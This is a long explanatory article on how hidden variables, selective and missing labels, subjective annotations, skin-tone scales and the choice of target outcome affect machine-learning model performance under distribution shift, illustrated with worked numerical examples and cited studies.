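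Choosing a different algorithm is a poor substitute for finding the missing variable. Methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. Accuracy on the source data was not a reliable guide to accuracy in deployment either. Among models moved from California to Puerto Rico, differences in source accuracy explained only 19% of the variation in deployment accuracy, compared with 84% under an artificial X shift in which the researchers changed the mix of ages.

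### When nobody can name the variable

A team that can't identify the hidden variable can collect labels from deployment instead. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican cases, chosen either at random or from the group that the tree identified, to the Californian training data. Cases from that group improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues call this result preliminary, and warn that concentrating data collection on a marginalised group can raise ethical and privacy concerns.

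Even fewer labels can help. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote each census record as text, used a language model to turn the text into an embedding, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. They then adjusted the network with 32 labelled cases from the new state and used another 32 to choose its settings. On a task about public health insurance, the adjustment raised performance by an average of 1.2 points over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs.

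Background knowledge about a place can also partly replace a missing variable. When Zeng and colleagues gave the network an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy, its F1 score on the same task rose by another 1.4 points on average. The description is the same for everyone in a state, so it can help with wage differences between states but can't show which individuals speak English. Finding the most useful background text took considerable work.

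### Cases that never reach the dataset

A condition that occurs in 0.1% of cases has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from 1,000 randomly chosen cases. A random sample needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and 30,000 to include 30 examples on average. Searching for examples deliberately takes much less effort, if the team can recognise the condition in advance.

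A larger random sample doesn't help if the collection process excludes a group. If a hospital sees no patients from a remote region, even ten years of its records won't include any. Fixing this requires collecting data somewhere else, but first someone has to notice that the group is missing. A population register linked to the hospital's records could show which residents never came. Local staff may know the reason, such as the cost of travel, and whether it also affects who will use the model.

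### Outcomes observed only for some cases

Sometimes a case is in the dataset but its outcome is missing because of an earlier decision. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns the result of a test only if a doctor orders it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses in detail. A court can observe whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if a judge releases them.

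Suppose that 1,000 people with the same recorded finances apply for a loan. A loan officer approves 600 of them, and 10% of these default. The data are compatible with any default rate for all applicants from 6%, if none of the other 400 would have defaulted, to 46%, if all of them would have.

If the officer decided using only recorded information, applicants with the same records should default at the same rate, and the answer is 10%. But the officer may have noticed something at the interview that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that in such cases the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

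The bank can narrow the range by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it lends to 50 of the 400 and 15 default, the estimated rate for all applicants is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%,

with a margin of error of about 5 points. Some outcomes are worth more than others. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies this idea to tail risk, the average loss among the worst cases, and ranks possible new outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost.

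Courts can't easily release defendants at random, but they may be able to use differences between judges. If two judges receive similar cases and one releases 90% of defendants while the other releases 60%, the lenient judge's records show what happened after release to many people whom the strict judge would have detained. They don't show this for the 10% whom the lenient judge detained.

Selective labels can also look like a Y|X shift. Suppose doctors at one hospital test patients with a fever for an infection only if they look very ill, and 60% of the tests are positive. Doctors at another hospital test every patient with a fever, and 20% of the tests are positive. If nobody recorded how ill the patients looked, the relation between fever and infection appears to differ between the hospitals, even if their patient populations are identical.

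Automatic retraining can make the problem worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Retraining on these outcomes pushes that type's score even higher each time. The rejected applicants produce no outcomes that could correct the model, so it can end up arbitrarily far from the right one.

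### Correcting for selection and shift together

A model may move to a new population when its source labels are also selective. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate its error in the new population by giving each labelled source case the weight

(frequency of its inputs in deployment / frequency in the source data) × (1 / chance that such a case has a label).

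The first factor corrects for the X shift and the second for selection. Suppose a source hospital has 800 younger and 200 older patients. Doctors tested 10% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones. Among those tested, the model was wrong about 20% of the younger patients and 5% of the older ones. In deployment, 60% of patients will be younger and 40% older.

| Correction | Weight of a younger patient | Weight of an older patient | Estimated error |
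|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 11.7% |
| X shift only | 0.75 | 2 | 8.5% |
| Selection only | 10 | 2 | 17.0% |
| Both | 7.5 | 4 | 14.0% |

The correct answer is 14% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5%). In this example, correcting only one of the problems gives a worse estimate than correcting neither, because the two errors partly cancel out.

Ulichney and Coston's full method combines the weights with a model that predicts the error from the inputs, which makes the method less sensitive to mistakes in either. On intensive-care records, it was more accurate than methods that corrected for only one problem. It assumes that testing doesn't depend on the outcome among patients with the same recorded inputs, and that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both places. A team can't check either assumption directly from the available data, so it needs someone who knows how doctors chose whom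 to test.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Sometimes no one can ethically collect the missing outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they think recovery is very unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether they would have recovered. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients. The outcome was unknown for 1,429 of them (57%), either for this reason or because another event, such as organ failure, prevented doctors from seeing whether they would recover.

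Counting all of these patients as unable to recover would train a model to predict when doctors stop treatment. Leaving them out would mean testing the model only on the other 43%. Shen and colleagues instead used expert estimates, three to five per patient, of the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for the patients whose outcomes were unknown. A standard test would not have detected this difference. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Neither result shows which model is right about the patients with unknown outcomes. The experts' judgements can show where a model's predictions look implausible, but they aren't ground truth,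 because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment.

### Inputs outside the source range

A model trained on patients aged 18 to 60 will still produce a prediction for an 85-year-old. We can't tell from the source data whether the relation between age and risk is different in deployment, because they include no 85-year-olds. Risk might keep rising after 60, level off or fall, and all three curves would fit the source data equally well. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of Y|X shift can take any value when deployment includes inputs that the source data lack. This is why the three-term decomposition uses only shared inputs.

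Chen and Xia propose a measure that works without shared inputs. It uses optimal transport to pair source cases with deployment cases that are as close as possible, then averages the difference between their outcomes. If 60-year-olds in the source data have a 20% risk and the nearest deployment patients are 70-year-olds with a 30% risk, that pair adds a difference of 10 percentage points to the average.

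The measure always has a definite value, but the value is hard to interpret. Those 10 points would appear even if risk rose with age in the same way in both places. The result also depends on how the analyst measures closeness, for example on how many years of age count as much as a given difference in blood pressure.

The most reliable remedy is to collect labelled cases from the missing range. Until then, expert knowledge can limit the possibilities. If doctors are confident that the risk never falls with age, and it is 20% at 60, they can infer that it is at least 20% at 85. If no one can justify such an assumption, the developers can exclude patients over 60 from the model's intended use.

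### Changes in what goes unrecorded

The rate at which values are missing is one dimension of distribution shift. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) worked with a health-care provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public health data suggested that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or mass vaccination site that didn't report to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate could suddenly double without any change in the patients.

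The effect on a model depends on whether the records distinguish "no" from "unknown". Suppose that 80% of patients have had the vaccine, and that the risk of severe illness is 2% for them and 10% for everyone else. If the hospital records only half of the vaccinations and enters "no" for all other patients, two-thirds of the patients marked "no" have actually had the vaccine. Their average risk is

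(2/3) × 2% + (1/3) × 10% ≈ 4.7%.

Once the new form captures every vaccination, "no" means unvaccinated and the risk is 10%. A model that still predicts 4.7% will underestimate the risk by about half. As with the streaming service's failed join, this Y|X shift exists only in the recorded data.

If the records had a separate "unknown" category, and values were missing at random, each category would keep its meaning. The new form would only make "unknown" rarer, which is an X shift. Zhou and colleagues show that the same holds if the chance of a missing value depends only on other variables that are always recorded. Storing missing values as "unknown" instead of zero or "no" is therefore an easy precaution.

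Without such a category, a model can do worse than one that always guesses the average. Suppose that y = 3x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and that x₂ = −3x₁ plus noise, so that the two variables' effects largely cancel out. If the deployment software stops recording x₁ and enters zero, the model predicts x₂ alone, without the 3x₁ term that offset it. If x₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, the model's mean squared error is 10, compared with 2 for guessing the average.

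Zhou and colleagues showed how to correct for such changes without knowing how many values are missing. If the true vaccination rate is constant and the recorded rate rises from 40% to 80%, the chance of recording a vaccination must have doubled, whatever the true rate is. For linear models, ratios like this are enough to calculate the adjustment. The method assumes that values go missing completely at random, but people vaccinated at a pharmacy may be healthier than those vaccinated in hospital. Linking the hospital's records to a vaccination register would avoid the assumption, because the register would show which patients had received a dose, while the regional totals could only show that many records were incomplete.

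## Subjective labels and categories

Even when every case has a label, another person might have labelled it differently. People use judgement when they decide on the ground truth, define the categories of a dimension such as skin tone, and choose which outcome a model should predict. Each of these decisions can hide a dimension that affects performance, or make a harmless one look harmful.

### What a facial expression label means

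Facial expression software usually sorts faces into anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. *Going Deeper in Facial Expression Recognition using Deep Neural Networks* (Mollahosseini, Chan and Mahoor, 2015) tested AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on seven datasets. The range that Groh cites comes from these results, which are shown in the table.

| Dataset | Source of the expressions | Share with the most common label | AlexNet's accuracy |
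|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPIE | People following instructions | 56% | 94.8% |
| CK+ | People displaying expressions for a camera | 27% | 92.2% |
| FERA | Actors | 30% | 77.4% |
| FER2013 | Google image search | 25% | 61.1% |
| DISFA | People watching a video | 54% | 56.1% |
| MMI | People following instructions | 24% | 56.0% |
| SFEW | Frames from films | 17% | 48.6% |

The third column, calculated from the paper's image counts, shows roughly how often a program would be right if it always gave the most common answer. AlexNet did little better than this on DISFA, where most faces are neutral, but much better on SFEW, even though its accuracy was lower there.

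The two highest scores are for posed expressions, but the expressions in MMI are also posed, and AlexNet did no better on them than on the spontaneous ones in DISFA. The difference between posed and spontaneous expressions therefore can't explain the whole range of scores.

The labels also mean different things. In MultiPIE, a label records what the researchers told the person to do. For DISFA, coders recorded facial muscle movements, which Mollahosseini and colleagues converted into emotions using a set of rules. Neither label records what the person felt. Moving from posed to spontaneous faces can therefore change both the inputs and the meaning of the labels.

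Mollahosseini and colleagues also trained their own network on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh. Its accuracy ranged from 34.0% to 64.2% across the test datasets. On MultiPIE it scored 45.7%, compared with 94.7% when its training data included other people from MultiPIE. Lighting, pose and labelling all differ between the datasets, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the labels.

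An observer can also disagree with the person in the picture, as in Groh's example of employees who fake smiles to appease their managers. Suppose a model labels 100 smiling employees as happy. Observers agree with the model about 95 of them, but only 70 employees say they were happy. The model's accuracy is 95% if observers provide the ground truth and 70% if the employees do. If the test set contains only observers' labels, no analysis of the model's errors will reveal the faked smiles, because the model's answers on them count as correct.

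### Keeping individual judgements

Teams often ask several annotators to label each example and keep only the majority's answer. This removes many careless mistakes, but it also hides how the labels depend on who is judging.

Suppose that 10% of group A and 80% of group B find a comment toxic. If 80% of the annotators belong to group A and the rest to group B, 24% of all annotators find it toxic and the majority label is "not toxic". On a forum where 70% of the users belong to group B and the rest to group A, 59% would find it toxic. The comment is the same but the majority label has changed, so this is a Y|X shift. A team could predict this shift if it had kept each annotator's answer and group, but not from the majority label alone.

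*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) keeps the individual ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. In one part, 123 US raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. A second part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation.

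Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A safety filter that matched the majority perfectly would therefore have a 34% error rate when measured against the experts' labels. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary conversations, because the people talking to the chatbot here were trying to provoke unsafe answers.

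With the individual ratings, a team can group raters by background and calculate a model's error rate against each group's answers. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics influenced the ratings more than others, so a team would have to test which ones matter for its task.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, use individual labels to let developers choose whose judgement a model follows. Their method has four steps:

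1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment.
2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups.
3. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description and predicts their ratings.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for detecting toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people. These juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The method predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

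The jurors' votes are still predictions. If the dataset has only a few non-binary annotators, increasing their weight 31.5 times makes the verdict depend heavily on how well the model predicts those few people's votes, and they may not be typical of non-binary people.

### Skin-tone scales

The categories that describe a dimension can be as subjective as the ground truth. The Fitzpatrick scale began as a way to estimate how easily skin burns in ultraviolet light, and its two darkest types were added later. The newer Monk scale has ten shades and is meant to describe how skin looks.

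Moving the boundary between two categories can change the size of a disparity. Suppose that a model has the following error rates:

| Skin tone | People | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 | 5% |
| Medium | 100 | 10% |
| Dark | 20 | 30% |

If an auditor groups medium skin with dark, the error rates are 5% for lighter skin and 13% for darker skin, a difference of about 8 points. If the auditor groups it with light instead, the rates are 6% and 30%, a difference of about 24 points.

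People also put the boundaries between skin tone categories in different places. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated the faces of 90 hospital patients on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. They mostly agreed about which patients were darker, with rank agreement of 0.90 out of 1 for Fitzpatrick and 0.85 for Monk. They agreed much less about the categories, scoring 0.41 on both scales, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two auditors could therefore rank patients in the same order and still disagree about who belongs in the "dark" group.

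The annotators' ratings were closer to the middle of the scales than the patients' self-ratings. Cu and colleagues suggest that annotators may avoid extreme values. Part of the pattern would also appear by chance, because when one person picks an extreme value by mistake, another will usually pick a less extreme one. The patients also rated themselves without a mirror or photograph.

Other studies found closer agreement, especially when they counted neighbouring shades as a match. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators chose the same Monk shade 38.8% of the time and were within one shade 88% of the time. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) compared photographers' ratings with those of Ellis Monk, who created the scale. The median rating of five photographers was within one shade of Monk's for 89% of images in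 India and 83% in the United States.

Schumann and colleagues then collected 25 ratings per image from crowdworkers in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. Workers within each region agreed closely, but ratings differed systematically between regions. The median over all regions was within one shade of Monk's rating for 18 of 19 people. A team that wants to follow Monk's intention should therefore combine regions, but doing so would hide how people in any one country see skin tone.

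The type of photograph also affects how much annotators agree about skin tone. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found, in an experiment with 165 annotators, that agreement was higher for portraits than for medical images of skin. The choice between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales had no significant effect on agreement. The paper notes that a face provides more context but may also lead annotators to judge by race.

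Two scales can lead to different conclusions about a model even if they produce similar agreement. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a melanoma classifier on 587 harmless skin lesions. The classifier's risk scores differed more between shades far apart on the Monk scale than between types far apart on the Fitzpatrick scale, so an audit using only Fitzpatrick could underestimate the effect of skin tone. But some of that gap may come from Monk having ten categories rather than six, which leaves fewer lesions in each, and the measure of difference tends to be larger in small groups by chance alone.

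*Beyond Fitzpatrick* found the opposite pattern in a program that classifies skin tone. The program's accuracy differed significantly between lighter and darker skin on the Fitzpatrick scale but not on the Monk scale. The program was only 0% to 20% accurate on the Fitzpatrick scale, so the difference may reflect a poor match between the program and the scale.

Measuring skin tone automatically still involves subjective choices. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) sorted the same faces into light, medium and dark groups by two methods, one using the skin's lightness and yellowness and the other its lightness and hue. The gap in F1 score between an emotion classifier's best and worst groups was 0.050 with the first method and 0.080 with the second. Cabanas and colleagues think the larger figure is more accurate because lighting distorts the yellowness method more. However, they had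 no direct measurements of the people's skin, and the second method put only 52 of 2,864 test images in the dark group. With eight emotions, that averages fewer than seven images per emotion, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

Lighting can also create a false dimension of shift. Weir and colleagues' raters chose skin shades that were 0.7 steps lighter on average when they worked from photographs taken in white light than when they saw the patients in person. If dim photographs have the reverse effect, a model that fails in dim light will appear to fail on dark skin.

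### Choosing the outcome

A model can predict its target outcome accurately for every group and still serve one group badly. Two of Groh's examples of useful dimensions come from studies in which researchers changed the outcome being predicted.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

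The program's scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so race didn't appear to matter. But Black patients had considerably more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Using cost as the outcome can also create a false dimension of shift. If one hospital raises its prices by 20%, the program will underestimate costs there, although the patients are no sicker. An analyst would find a Y|X shift at that hospital and might look for a medical cause that doesn't exist.

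Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays received the same arthritis grade from radiologists, which suggested that the cause lay outside the knee. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to predict patients' own pain reports from the X-rays. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial disparity in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades missed. A model trained to reproduce the grades could have matched the radiologists perfectly without revealing this.

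The replacement outcomes have weaknesses too. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic illness before it appears in the records, so counting illnesses may still underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care. Two patients with the same pain may rate it differently. To avoid relying on one flawed outcome, a team can score the same predictions against several, such as cost, recorded illnesses and emergency admissions. If the predictions score well for a group on one outcome and badly on another, the team should find out why before deciding that group membership is harmless.

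### Telling error from real disagreement

Annotators sometimes disagree because they are tired, misread the instructions or click the wrong button, rather than because they have legitimately different perspectives. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that where only one label can be correct, disagreement can be a sign of error. If a suspension bridge in ImageNet is mislabelled, treating that label as a valid perspective would make the test less accurate.

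Skin colour is partly a question of this kind, because an instrument can measure it, whereas no instrument can measure whether a comment is offensive. When Weir and colleagues pressed a colorimeter against the skin, repeated readings agreed almost perfectly (0.98 out of 1). But a team can't use a colorimeter on people it has only seen in photographs, and the skin colours that Weir and colleagues calculated from close-up images agreed very poorly with the colorimeter readings.

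Repeated labelling can help in both situations. If the same person gives different answers to the same question on different days, at least one answer is probably a slip. If people are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably have different standards.

Suppose that annotators give an answer they don't mean 10% of the time. The chance that one person gives two different answers to the same yes-or-no question is

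2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Two people who share the same view will also disagree 18% of the time, while two people with opposite views will disagree 82% of the time. If pairs of annotators actually disagree 40% of the time, the share d of pairs with opposite views satisfies

0.82 × d + 0.18 × (1 − d) = 0.40,

which gives d ≈ 34%. Correcting every slip would therefore reduce the disagreement from 40% to about 34%, but no further.

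The annotators in Cu and colleagues' study rated each part of a patient's face three times. Each annotator's own ratings were highly consistent, with scores between 0.88 and 0.93. This consistency suggests that random slips explain little of the disagreement between annotators, although the score of 0.41 for agreement between them isn't directly comparable with these scores.

Repeated labels are useful only if they are independent, because annotators who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. Schumann and colleagues reduced this problem by waiting about a week before showing the photographers the same people again, in different lighting and mixed with pictures of other people.

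An annotator can also make the same mistake every time, for example by misunderstanding the instructions, and repeating the task won't reveal this. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators to explain their labels. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which can depend on how a reader interprets an ambiguous word. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label counts as an error if it has no valid explanation, and otherwise as real variation, even if few people chose it. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors but did worse than people, though newer models may do better.

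Aroyo and colleagues looked for signs of careless work, such as finishing much faster than other raters or giving every conversation the same label, rather than removing everyone who often disagreed with the majority. Removing frequent dissenters would be simpler, but it could exclude a minority group whose members have good reasons for their answers. The researchers excluded 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis but kept their ratings in the published dataset, so others can check whether the exclusions affected one group more than another. They acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

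More labels also make averages more reliable. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula that Schumann and colleagues used gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.5, five ratings give a reliability of 0.83 and ten give 0.91. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten ratings for difficult images, two from each of five regions. Ten ratings from one region would reduce random error just as well, but the labels would still contain that region's systematic difference, and nobody could detect it from those ratings alone.
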